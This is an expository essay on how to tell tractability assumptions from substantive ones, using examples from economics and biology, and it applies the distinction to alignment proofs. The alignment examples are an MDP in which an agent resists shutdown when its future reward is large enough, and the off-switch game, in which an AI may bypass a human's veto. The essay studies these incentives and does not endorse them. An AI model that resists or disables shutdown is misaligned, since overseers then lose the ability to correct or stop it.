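# Tractability Assumptions and Substantive Assumptions in Alignment Proofs

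## Two kinds of assumption in a proof, and the vocabulary of decision problems

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend for them. In the mathematical part of this work, a researcher describes an agent and its surroundings in a few equations and then proves, for example, that the agent will let a person switch it off, or that most of the goals it could have would favour gathering resources. These theorems hold in simplified worlds, where the next state may depend only on the present one, the agent or the human may see everything, later rewards may count for less, or the interaction may end after a fixed number of steps. Some of these assumptions only make the derivation possible, while others are the reason the conclusion holds, and anyone who wants to apply a theorem to a real system needs to know which is which.

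Biologists faced the same difficulty in the 1960s. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) estimated that a faithful model of interacting, evolving species would require perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of measured parameters. Even if someone could solve the equations, the solution would be too complicated to mean anything. Biologists therefore simplify, which makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the details of the simplifications. Mathematical models lack the shared understanding that people have of maps. Everyone knows that neighbouring places on a map are neighbours on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper.

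Levins gave an example of a result that depends on a model's simplifications. The logistic equation for population growth is dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the size of the population, r its intrinsic rate of increase and K the number the environment can support. One can derive from this equation that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations. The derivation works because r has two effects. It speeds growth when the population is below K, as intended, but it also speeds the decline when the population is above K, which nobody intended and which may not be true of real animals. Adding a term −px for losses to outside predators can reverse the result. If K stays constant and r exceeds p, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. Levins's remedy was to derive a result again from models with different simplifications, which philosophers now call robustness analysis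 and still argue about.

### Substantive and tractability assumptions

The names for the two kinds of assumption come from the philosophy of economics. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) sort assumptions by their role in a model. Their "substantial" assumptions identify the causal factors that make up the mechanism the modeller wants to make claims about. Their tractability assumptions serve only to make the mathematics workable, and the modeller hopes that anything false in them doesn't affect the result. They also recognise Galilean assumptions, which isolate the main mechanism by removing a factor known to disturb it, as a physicist removes friction.

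A *substantive assumption* represents what produces a result, so the conclusion changes or fails without it. An author makes a *tractability assumption* to derive the result, not because it describes what produces the result. This distinction also applies to theorems about AI agents, though such a theorem need not describe a causal mechanism as a model of an economy does.

A single line in a proof can contain both a tractability assumption and a substantive one. Suppose a model assumes Y = aX with a > 0, and a later proof reaches the same conclusion from the weaker premise that Y increases with X. Then linearity was a tractability assumption, and the positive direction of the relationship was substantive. Kuorikoski and colleagues give this example and add that, outside a few clear cases, it is hard to know in advance which kind an assumption is.

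Their classification grew out of an older debate. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", and many economists took this to mean that they did not need to worry about whether their assumptions were true. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had conflated three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has a negligible effect on the phenomenon under study. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption is a temporary simplification used in developing the theory. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, repeats Musgrave's example, "assume that the budget is balanced". This can mean that the state of the budget makes no detectable difference, that what follows holds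 only for balanced budgets, or that the budget is treated as balanced for now, to be revisited later. Musgrave suspected that economists under criticism shift from the boldest of these readings to the weakest without noticing.

Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, refined the scheme, among other changes replacing the term "heuristic" assumptions with "early-step" assumptions. Hindriks added the term "tractability assumption" and distinguished an assumption from the reason for making it. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, uses the example of Robert Solow's 1957 attempt to measure productivity growth. Solow's formula needed marginal cost, the cost of the last unit made, which no statistical agency reports. Under perfect competition price equals marginal cost, and prices are easy to find, so Solow assumed perfect competition.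 The first-order assumption is that competition is perfect. The second-order assumption is a claim about why the first is made, here that the measurement is impossible without it. Hindriks (2006), in *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, argues that a false first-order assumption often does no harm, but that the stated reason for making it should be true.

Solow's assumption did some harm. Measured productivity growth rose in booms and fell in recessions, and the economist Robert Hall later traced at least part of that pattern to the failure of perfect competition. The fact that an author made an assumption for convenience is no evidence that it is harmless. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?*, objects to the category as a whole because it groups assumptions by why someone introduced them, and assumptions with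 the same motive can raise quite different worries. For example, Newton treated each planet as if it were the only one orbiting the sun because the mathematics for several planets did not yet exist, but it was obvious what the more accurate assumption would be. An economist choosing a formula for consumers' preferences may have no uniquely correct one to aim at.

Discussions of a theorem often conflate three questions about an assumption: whether it is false of the systems we care about, whether this particular proof uses it, and whether the conclusion fails without it. We answer the first by looking at the world and the second by reading the proof, but neither answer settles the third. A proof that derives C from A and B shows that A and B together are enough. Without A, that proof fails, but C may still be true, and somebody may find a way to prove it from B alone. Showing that C needs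 A requires a case in which B holds but A and C are both false, while showing that C does not need A requires a new proof. Critics of a theorem often point out only that an assumption is unrealistic, which answers just the first question. Defenders sometimes reply that the assumption is "just technical", but that is a claim about the third question and requires its own argument.

### Markov decision processes

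Most of the theorems concern an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, and the standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. A policy specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total reward.

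A very small MDP can illustrate all the vocabulary. An agent is running, and at some point its operators start to shut it down. If the agent complies, it is off for good. If it resists, it incurs a penalty of c but keeps running, and the operators cannot try again. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step while it runs and 0 once it is off. The four states are running, shutdown under way, secured against shutdown, and off.

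The Markov property holds when the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The four states satisfy it as described, but they would not if resistance succeeded only after the agent had run for at least twenty steps. The modeller could then restore the property by including the number of steps in the state, though this would make the model larger. Similarly, a reward is Markov if it depends only on the present state, action or transition. A bonus for twenty steps without a fault is not a Markov reward in the four-state model, because those states do not record faults.

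Full observability means that a particular party sees the whole state, and it matters which party. The AI has it if it can always tell whether a shutdown is under way, and the operators have it if they can always tell whether the agent has secured itself. Either can be true without the other. When the AI sees only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the agent may have to base its actions on everything it has observed so far.

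If an agent runs forever and receives a reward of 1 at each step, its total reward is infinite, and totals cannot rank two policies when both are infinite. Authors avoid this problem in two main ways. One is to use a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 three steps away counts as γ³. The sum is finite when γ is below 1. The other is to limit the horizon, which is the number of future steps that count in the agent's objective.

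Either discounting or a finite horizon can serve as the simplifying assumption. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the discounted model as "more mathematically tractable" than the finite-horizon one. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) treats discounting as the typical choice and fixes a finite lifetime to simplify. Being interchangeable in this way doesn't make either assumption unimportant, because "let γ be less than 1" is ambiguous. It may mean that distant rewards make no difference to the behaviour in question, that the theorem covers only agents that discount, or merely that the sum has to converge. Because builders often choose γ themselves, it may also be a *design condition*, an assumption that they undertake to make true.

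### What it is worth to stay on

Suppose the operators begin the shutdown now. Any reward the agent earns in the present step is the same whether it complies or resists, so it drops out of the comparison. Complying brings 0 from then on. Resisting costs c now and brings 1 at every later step, which with discounting is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

If S is the sum, then S = γ + γS, and solving for S gives the right-hand side. The optimal policy is therefore to resist when γ/(1 − γ) > c. At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the agent resists if the penalty c for resisting is 5 and complies if it is 12.

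Now suppose the agent doesn't discount and has exactly 9 steps left after the present one. It gains 1 at each of those steps by resisting, so it resists when 9 > c, the same threshold as with discounting.

This is no accident of the numbers. Discounting has a second reading, in which nobody cares less about the future but the process may stop. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) sets it out for engineering: take an undiscounted process that terminates with probability 1 − γ at every step, independently of the states it passes through, and γ appears as the chance of surviving each step. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the mean lifetime that goes with a discount factor, which is γ/(1 − γ) periods, or 19 for a factor of 0.95. For 0.9 it is 9. An agent with γ = 0.9 thus behaves like an agent that does not discount at all and expects,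 on average, nine more steps. (The chance of stopping has to be something the agent cannot influence, like a power cut. The operators' button is a separate matter.)

Changing the size of the bound moves the threshold, even though its form can change without doing so. At γ = 0.5 the threshold is 1, and the agent that gave up 5 units of reward to resist now complies. At the other extreme, the engineering paper describes a process sampled once an hour that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. This gives a γ of about 0.999998, which would put the threshold in the shutdown problem near 490,000. The agent resists because of the amount of future reward at stake. So for the conclusion "the agent resists now", the choice between discounting and a cut-off is a tractability assumption, while the number used in either is a substantive one. Marcus Hutter makes the underlying point in *Universal Algorithmic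 Intelligence*, where discounting seems to avoid an arbitrary horizon but introduces an arbitrary time scale of its own, 1/(1 − γ). Although either device can be dropped on its own, dropping both makes the threshold infinite, so the agent resists no matter what finite amount of reward it must give up.

The match is exact only because the reward is constant. If the agent's only reward were a single payment of 100, twelve steps away, an agent with nine steps left would value it at 0 and an agent with γ = 0.9 would value it at about 28. A horizon and a discount can still lead to the same choice when rewards are uneven. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with three actions, which lead after increasing delays to steady rewards of 2, 10 and 11 per step. Over five steps the totals are 6, 0 and 0, so the first action is best. With γ = 0.9 they are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best.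 Here too, the choice depends more on how far ahead the agent looks than on whether it uses a horizon or a discount, since γ = 0.2 makes the first action best again, and a horizon of ten steps gives 16, 50 and 44, which favours the second.

### Resisting at every time

The discussion so far concerned a single decision. Suppose instead that a theorem concludes that the agent resists whenever the operators try, early or late. Let the cost be 5.

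The discounting agent always has the same endless future ahead of it, so its threshold stays at 9 and it always resists. The agent with a fixed end date also starts at 9, but its threshold falls by one with each step. It still resists with six steps left, breaks even with five, and complies with four. Lowering the cost only postpones this, because at the final step the agent has nothing left to protect and any positive cost makes it comply. The conclusion therefore holds only for the discounting agent, even though both agents start with the same threshold.

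| Bound on future reward | Threshold at the start | Threshold five steps later | Resists at every time if c = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| Fixed end, 9 steps left at the start | 9 | 4 | No |
| Moving window, always the next 9 steps | 9 | 9 | Yes |

The moving window in the last row shows that a finite horizon alone does not stop the resistance. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes a fixed lifetime, after which the agent cares about nothing, from a constant horizon, under which it always looks the same number of steps ahead. An agent gets nearer to its end only if the end has a known date, so the threshold does not fall under a constant horizon. It also does not fall for the discounting agent on the survival reading, because a constant chance of stopping at each step leaves nine more steps to expect no matter how many have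 gone by.

A constant horizon can make an agent abandon its own plans, which may be why theorists often avoid it. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent that looks two steps ahead moves right, intending to move up at the next step and collect a reward of 2/3. At the next step, its horizon has also moved forward a step, and moving right again looks better. The agent keeps moving right forever and collects nothing. A fixed lifetime and ordinary discounting with a constant γ both avoid this problem, but they differ on what happens near the end.

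The same assumption is a convenience for one conclusion and indispensable for another, so we can't tell which kind it is until we have stated the conclusion, including whether it covers one moment or all of them. Levins had seen this in population genetics. The founders of that field assumed a constant environment, though they knew environments vary, because they wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, the effect lies between the effects of those two constant values, so including the variation would only have complicated the answer. By 1966 biologists were asking how species adapt to varying environments, and to answer that they had to include the variation in the model.

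## Transport costs, predators and auctions: where the distinction was worked out

Modellers who cannot tell which assumptions produce a result can change one and try to derive the result again. In *de-idealisation*, they replace a false assumption with a more realistic one. In a test of *derivational robustness*, a term from the philosopher James Woodward, they replace it with a different assumption that may be just as false. Lisciandra (2017), in *Robustness analysis and tractability in modeling*, points out that philosophers often treat the two as the same, although they support a result in different ways. Ecologists, for instance, often treat time as continuous because equations in discrete time are much harder to solve. If somebody solved the discrete version and got a different answer, ecologists would believe the discrete version. In a robustness test, there is no such reason to believe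 one model over the others, so any support comes from their agreement.

### Industry under two kinds of transport cost

In 1991 the economist Paul Krugman published a model of why manufacturing gathers in one of two regions that start out identical. Farm workers are split equally between the regions and cannot move, but manufacturing workers can. Each firm makes its own variety of product, and its cost per unit falls as output rises. Consumers like variety, and manufactured goods cost something to ship.

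A firm that moves to a region brings workers, who are also customers, and the larger market attracts more firms. But firms in a crowded region face stiffer competition and higher input prices, and the farm workers in the other region still want goods. Krugman found that industry clusters when economies of scale are large, firms have strong market power and transport costs are low.

Krugman borrowed Paul Samuelson's assumption that part of every shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. This let him avoid modelling a realistic transport industry, which would have needed its own workers and prices. If a fifth melts, the firm must send 1.25 units to deliver one. A good priced at 10 at the factory therefore costs 12.50 on arrival, and one priced at 20 costs 25.

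Because the percentage lost never changes, iceberg costs combine easily with Krugman's assumption of a constant elasticity of demand, under which a 1% rise in the delivered price always cuts sales by the same percentage, σ. With iceberg costs, a 1% rise in the factory price also raises the delivered price by 1%, so the firm faces the same elasticity everywhere and charges one factory price. If carriers instead charge a flat amount t per unit, the elasticity with respect to the factory price p is σp/(p + t). With σ = 5, p = 10 and t = 2.5, it is 5 for local customers and 4 for distant ones, so the firm would charge a different factory price in each market, which makes the algebra harder.

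In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues derived the clustering result with linear transport costs instead of iceberg costs, and with a different formula for consumers' preferences that let elasticities vary with prices. The main conclusions still held, as they did in later papers where Ottaviano, alone or with co-authors, changed Krugman's production formula. Every version kept economies of scale, imperfect competition, costly transport and a mixture of mobile and immobile activities. Kuorikoski and colleagues infer that clustering depends on the size of transport costs, not their mathematical form. If so, the assumption that goods are costly to transport is substantive, and the assumption that part of each shipment melts in transit is a tractability assumption.

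Some of Krugman's other results were more fragile. In the original model, a small change in transport costs can cause industry to shift suddenly from dispersion to full concentration, and a temporary shock can have permanent effects. In Ottaviano's version, the shift is still sudden, but temporary shocks no longer have permanent effects. Diego Puga showed that the shift becomes gradual if the growing region suffers congestion or firms differ from one another. The choice of formulas can therefore affect conclusions about how industry comes to cluster without affecting the conclusion that it does.

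Krugman also left out the cost of shipping farm goods. When later economists added a high cost, industry stayed dispersed. Kuorikoski and colleagues do not count this as a defect in the theory, because farm transport costs exist and the model had isolated its mechanism from them. The changed result therefore suggests a new cause to look for in real economies. It would be more worrying if a result failed when one preference formula replaced another, because neither formula is clearly more realistic and economists could not say which feature of real economies had made the difference.

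### A poison that favours the prey

The standard example from biology is a pair of equations for predators and their prey, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here V is the number of prey, P the number of predators, r the growth rate of the prey, a the efficiency with which predators catch them, b the rate at which predators turn caught prey into offspring, and m the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall in cycles. Their averages over a cycle are the values at which neither population changes, V = m/(ab) and P = r/a.

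A poison that kills both species at a rate d lowers r to r − d and raises m to m + d. The average number of prey therefore rises to (m + d)/(ab), and the average number of predators falls to (r − d)/a. With r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, there are on average 10 prey and 10 predators without the poison. A poison with d = 0.2 changes these averages to 14 prey and 8 predators. Biologists call the general claim, that such a poison favours the prey, the Volterra principle.

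The second equation shows why it holds. The predators can maintain their numbers only if there are enough prey to make up for predator deaths, and the poison adds to those deaths. This explanation does not require the prey to have unlimited food, although the first equation assumes they do. If the growth term becomes rV(1 − V/K), where K = 100 is the number of prey the environment can support, the populations settle at 10 prey and 9 predators without the poison, and at 14 prey and 6.6 predators with it.

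In 2008, Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman derived the principle from many such variants, including models with chance fluctuations, models in which predators get full, and a simulation of individual animals that used no population equations. All of them kept the assumption that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Tim Räz later proved the principle for a more general model, provided that average numbers coincide with the equilibrium. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) discusses this result. Such a proof is better than a collection of agreeing models because it states what the result requires, so anyone can check whether a new case meets the condition. Kuorikoski and colleagues expect such proofs to be the exception in modelling.

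### Auctions and independent information

Auction theory has a case where the result fails. The revenue equivalence theorem states, roughly, that under certain conditions different auction formats bring the seller the same revenue on average. Suppose two bidders each value an item at an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely and neither value giving information about the other. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding their true value, so the seller receives the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3.

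If the winner pays their own bid, each bidder does best by bidding half their value, provided the rival does the same. A bidder with value v who bids x/2 then wins with probability x and expects a profit of x(v − x/2), which is greatest at x = v. The seller receives half the higher value. Since the higher value averages 2/3, average revenue is again 1/3.

A simpler case shows the effect of independence. Two bidders each value the item at 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The seller adds a side payment that depends only on the rival's bid. If the values are independent, a bidder's own value says nothing about the rival's bid, so low-value and high-value bidders expect the same side payment. If that payment averages zero for a low-value bidder, it also averages zero for a high-value bidder, and the seller's expected revenue stays at 0.25.

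Now suppose the two values match 80% of the time. The seller charges each bidder 4/15 if the rival bids 1 and pays them 1/15 if the rival bids 0. A bidder with value 0 expects to pay 0.2 × 4/15 − 0.8 × 1/15 = 0. A bidder with value 1 expects to pay 0.8 × 4/15 − 0.2 × 1/15 = 0.2, which equals their expected profit from the auction. Honest bidding is still best and the item still goes to whoever values it most, but the seller's revenue rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

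The theorem still holds when many of its other assumptions change, and Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova used it as a counterexample to the idea that robustness is a reason to believe a result. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) replied in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* that robustness is a property of the connection between the substantive assumptions and the result. Independent information is one of the substantive assumptions, so if it is false of an auction, the analysis has shown that the prediction of equal revenue depends on a false assumption.

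They add that such theorems can still be useful. The first theorem of welfare economics states that market equilibrium is efficient if, among other things, there is no pollution, there are no public goods and everyone has complete information. Even economists who developed the mathematics, such as Frank Hahn, read it as implying that real markets are inefficient, and others use it to find out why. A theorem that an AI will accept correction under conditions nobody can meet might serve a similar purpose, if its readers know which conditions the result depends on.

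The reply is logically sound, but it counts independence as substantive because the theorem fails without it, so nobody could have used the label to predict the failure.

### What agreement between models supports

Kuorikoski and colleagues describe a modeller who suspects that some mechanism, C, produces a result, R, but cannot derive R from C alone. Adding a convenient assumption, T₁, makes the derivation possible, but T₁ might then be responsible for R. Other modellers then derive R from C using T₂ or T₃ in place of T₁. If these assumptions are false in different ways, it becomes less likely that R is a by-product of any one of them and more likely that it depends on C.

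The account requires T₁ and T₂ to be independent in the sense that the modeller has no positive reason to think that if T₁ distorts the result in a certain way, T₂ does too. The models as wholes are not independent, because they share C. For example, iceberg and linear transport costs both increase with distance, which is realistic, and they need to be independent only in what each adds to that shared assumption.

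None of this is empirical confirmation, as Kuorikoski and colleagues state in both papers. Robustness cannot show that C is true, and if C has no empirical merit, agreement among a hundred models containing it has no evidential value. They claim that someone who already has some confidence in C, and little in T₁, may reasonably become more confident in R on learning that R does not need T₁. They add that testing a prediction derived from credible assumptions makes more sense than testing one derived from the premise that cats are remote-controlled Martian robots.

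No judgement of independence is necessary when T₁ and T₂ cover every possibility between them. If R then follows from C with either, it follows from C alone, by ordinary proof by cases. Kuorikoski and colleagues do not require such coverage, since nobody can list every possible formula for consumers' preferences. Fuller and Schulz (2021), in *Idealizations and Partitions*, argue that idealisations sometimes cover every possibility, and that modellers can then discharge them together. In sequential decision theory, for example, a proof for discount factors below 1 and another for a factor of exactly 1 would cover every agent with a constant, positive discount factor.

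### The false assumptions that remain

Robustness analysis usually leaves many false assumptions in the models. *Buyer beware* (Alexandrova and Odenbaugh 2011) concludes that it is a method of discovery, not confirmation. The paper argues that a family of models cannot specify a causal mechanism until all its false assumptions are removed. One of its examples is Henry Horn's model of how the mix of species in a forest changes over time. Horn checked that the result did not depend on the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but he left other false assumptions in place.

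Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that one such check is not enough to make a result credible. They reject the demand for a complete set of checks, because only reality could satisfy it. By that standard, a model with a slightly inaccurate gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all.

Odenbaugh later put the objection as a dilemma. The assumption that replaces a worrying idealisation is either true, in which case the modeller can use it and has no need of robustness, or another idealisation, in which case the worry remains. Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, also offers a way out, which is to ask what the sceptic is worried about. A sceptic who objects to all idealisation has to give up the scientific study of complex systems, but one who objects to a particular idealisation can learn something from seeing it replaced. This seems right, but the benefit is limited to the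 idealisation that was replaced. Readers of Horn's model can stop worrying about the instant replacement of trees, but they have no new reason to trust the rest of the model.

### Whether the lies are independent

Levins summed up his method in the phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and critics have objected most to the word "independent". Alexandrova and Odenbaugh suspect that modellers take their alternatives from a shared toolbox and choose the ones that deliver the result they want. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that rival modellers have an incentive to show that a result is fragile. They would bet that this outweighs any bias towards agreement, though they admit that they do not know. They also concede that robustness analysis cannot help a field whose researchers never question its core assumptions. William Wimsatt described such a case in evolutionary biology,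 where many different models led to the conclusion that selection between groups has no causal effect. He attributed this to a hidden assumption that all the models shared.

Harris argues that the problem is not only that models share the same tools. If bathroom scales from several manufacturers all show that a person weighs 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them all to be wrong in the same way. The scales agree because the person's weight causes their readings. A fact about the world does not cause a derivation on paper in this way, so if several models with different false assumptions all imply a true conclusion, its truth does not explain why they agree.

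Kuorikoski and colleagues had expressed independence in terms of probability. Given that the result is correct, learning that one model yields it should not change how likely we think it is that another will. Harris replies that it must change our estimate, because the models share C. Suppose a modeller knows that poison favours prey but does not know why. The modeller thinks C is as likely as not to drive the result in models of this kind. If it does, 90% of the models containing C yield the result, and if it does not, 10% do. Before anyone has solved a model, the probability that the second one will yield the result is 50%. It rises to 82% once the first has yielded it.

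In the same calculation, confidence that R depends on C *in the models* rises from 50% to 90% after the first derivation and to nearly 99% after the second. So agreement can be informative without the independence that Kuorikoski and colleagues ask for, but only about the models. Harris accuses them of sliding from "in the models, R depends on C" to "in the world, R depends on C". A revised argument assumes independence given that R does depend on C in the world. It looks better to Harris at first sight but still fails in most cases, if not all. The objection does not affect claims about derivability alone, because a proof of R from C and T₂ shows that R can be derived without T₁, whatever the probabilities.

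### Exchanging one assumption at a time

All of this supposes that a modeller can replace one assumption with another. Lisciandra cites Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as a case where this is easy. In the model, two kinds of coins on a checkerboard move until at least half of each coin's neighbours are of its own kind, and they end up in separate clusters. A modeller can change the starting positions or the size of a neighbourhood without changing anything else.

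In Krugman's model, by contrast, goods melt in transit. If a tenth of a shipment melts in every 100 kilometres, a firm must send 1.11 units to deliver one over 100 kilometres, 1.23 over 200 and 1.37 over 300, so each stretch adds more to the cost than the one before. Critics find this implausible, and the obvious test is to let costs rise more slowly with distance. But the rising pattern follows from the mathematics of the whole model, and the economist Philip McCann judged traditional transport costs to be analytically incompatible with models of Krugman's type. Similarly, Weisberg and Reisman had to add new factors, such as a limit on population density, to get comparable results from their simulation of individual predators and prey. Lisciandra argues that when so much changes at once, we learn nothing about the role of the original assumption from the fact that the results agree.

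O'Loughlin and Li (2022), in *Model robustness in economics*, reply that Lisciandra wants to hold the wrong thing fixed. They argue that a robustness test should keep the component of the model, such as the fact that transport is costly, and vary the mathematics that expresses it. It does not matter to them if the old formula's mathematical properties disappear. Where the new formula could introduce errors, they recommend analysing those errors and looking for independent empirical support.

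Ottaviano's model replaced both the iceberg transport costs and the preferences, and industry still clustered. So clustering does not depend on iceberg costs, however many other assumptions changed. If industry had not clustered, economists could not have told which replacement was responsible. Changing several assumptions at once can therefore show that a result does not depend on a particular one, but it is a poor way to find out what the result does depend on.

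A more radical objection is that models have no separable parts to exchange. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (Rice, 2019) argues that most accounts of modelling divide a model into accurate parts, which explain its success, and inaccurate parts, which distort only what is irrelevant. Rice thinks the best scientific models can seldom be divided this way and should be treated as distorted throughout. If so, it makes little sense to call the iceberg assumption a harmless falsehood in an otherwise accurate model.

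Rice's objection is weaker against a theorem than against an explanation, because the premises of a proof are separate statements and a reader can check whether the derivation uses each one. The difficulty returns when we ask which premises are true of a real system. A constant elasticity of demand, for instance, may have no counterpart in the world when considered separately from the preferences and market structure that give it meaning in the model.

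### Assumptions with an obvious replacement

Fuller accepts that robustness tests can do what their defenders want, but objects to prescribing them for all tractability assumptions. The argument builds on Woodward's observation that fragility is sometimes no cause for concern. Newton's law of gravitation gives wrong orbits if one changes the gravitational constant, but this does not count against the law, because there is strong independent evidence that the constant has one stable value. Fragility is a concern in economic models of how much people care about one another's payoffs, because the evidence does not single out one set of parameter values, and the values probably vary between people and situations.

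Some tractability assumptions have a known, more realistic alternative, and others don't. Where no formula is uniquely correct, as with consumers' preferences, it makes sense to try several. But populations consist of whole animals, so a model that treats them as continuous has an obvious correction, and if the corrected model gave a different result, one would accept that result. Even when every formula is strictly false, one may be more accurate than the others, as Harris notes of the rate at which predators catch prey. Knowing that an assumption is convenient is therefore not enough to decide how to test it. One has to ask whether anyone knows of a better assumption and, if so, whether the derivation can be done with it. In alignment proofs, the assumption that a human sees everything has an obvious, more realistic alternative, while a particular formula for human error may not.

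### How the iceberg became a convention

Modellers do not always replace the assumptions they made for convenience. In a 1952 paper on international trade, Samuelson used the iceberg assumption, under which part of a shipment melts away in transit. By 1998 Krugman was praising the "spectacular synergy" between this assumption and the market structure of the new economic geography models, since it removed the need to model a transport industry and preserved the constant elasticity of demand. The next year Walter Isard, another economist in the field, wrote that the field's first advance would be to drop it. In 2007 Bernard Fingleton and Philip McCann complained that these models represented geography only through the iceberg assumption, whose properties they called implausible and contrary to most of the evidence. The World Bank's 2009 *World Development Report* objected that by assuming away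 the internal workings of transport, modellers had also assumed away the questions that matter most for policy.

Other convenient assumptions have lasted in the same way. Economists defend single representative consumers, full information and zero profits on grounds of tractability, and ecologists keep using differential equations for populations they know to be discrete. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has complained that economists rarely test their tractability assumptions, the ones that most need testing. Hindriks finds that relaxing these assumptions has been an important source of progress in economics, which suggests that neglecting them holds the field back.

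Economists' standards for criticism may help explain why the neglect persists. Kuorikoski and colleagues observe that economics journals take an objection to an unrealistic assumption seriously only if it comes with a formal model showing what changes without the assumption. They see this as a sign that economists care about robustness, since a false assumption may turn out not to matter. But the rule also makes the assumptions that are hardest to replace the hardest to criticize, because a critic who cannot solve the model without iceberg transport costs cannot publish the objection.

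## The off-switch game: does the human need to see everything?

Since 2016, critics of the off-switch game have mostly met the standard that economics journals set, by replacing its assumptions, usually one at a time, and working out what the AI does in the new game. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an AI's incentive to let a person switch it off. An AI with almost any goal seems to have a reason to prevent this because, as co-author Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper's theorem gives conditions under which an AI that works for a human, and is unsure what the human wants, does better by not disabling the switch.

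In the game, the AI is considering an action, such as booking a hotel, that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human, who either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0. Both players receive the same payoff because the AI's objective is to do as well as possible for the human. They play only once.

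### Why an uncertain AI waits

An AI that doesn't wait has to rely on its own estimate. It acts if the average value E[U] is positive and switches itself off otherwise, so it can expect max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and vetoes it when U is negative. The payoff is then max(U, 0), which is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, whatever U turns out to be. Taking averages gives

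E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

so waiting is never worse than the best alternative. It is strictly better if the AI thinks that the action might be good and also that it might be harmful.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates this with a hotel example of Russell's. Suppose the booking is equally likely to be worth anything between −40 and 60. Booking at once yields 10 on average. If the AI waits, the human approves 60% of the time, and the bookings they approve are worth 30 on average, so waiting yields 18. Now suppose the range is −10 to 90. The AI is 90% sure the human wants the hotel, but waiting still yields 40.5 on average, slightly more than the 40 from booking at once.

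The argument would fail if shutdowns came at random, because waiting would then yield only a fixed fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Waiting helps because the human's veto depends on U. It also matters that the AI is uncertain, since an AI that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a perfectly rational human and loses by waiting for one who might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the incentive to wait to the AI's uncertainty about the human's preferences and the human's ability to act on them.

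### Bell curves and noisy humans

To study humans who make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added two assumptions. The first is that the AI's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The second is that the human follows a soft-max rule, allowing the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more noise. This human errs mainly when little is at stake. With β = 10, they wrongly allow an action worth −1 about 48% of the time, but one worth −40 only about 2% of the time.

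Under these assumptions, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is σ²s − |μ|c, where s is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U, and c is the probability that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is the gain from the human being more likely to approve when U is higher, and the second is what the AI would lose if the human overruled it at random. When the AI is confident and the human unreliable, the second term is larger, so the AI does better not to wait. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

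Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, replaced the bell curve with an arbitrary belief and the soft-max rule with an arbitrary pattern of human error. They found that the AI's best choice depends on only five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each of those two cases. Waiting yields

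P(good) × P(human right, if good) × average if good + P(bad) × P(human wrong, if bad) × average if bad.

(The theorem as printed has the human right, not wrong, in the second term, but the proof gives the correct version.)

If the human errs with probability e in either case, waiting yields 18 − 26e in the first hotel example, which beats the 10 from booking at once if e is below about 31%. In the second example, waiting yields 40.5 − 41e, which beats the 40 from booking at once only if e is below about 1.2%. So a confident AI tolerates much less human error than an unsure one. This trade-off holds without assuming a bell curve or a soft-max human, so both are tractability assumptions for that conclusion.

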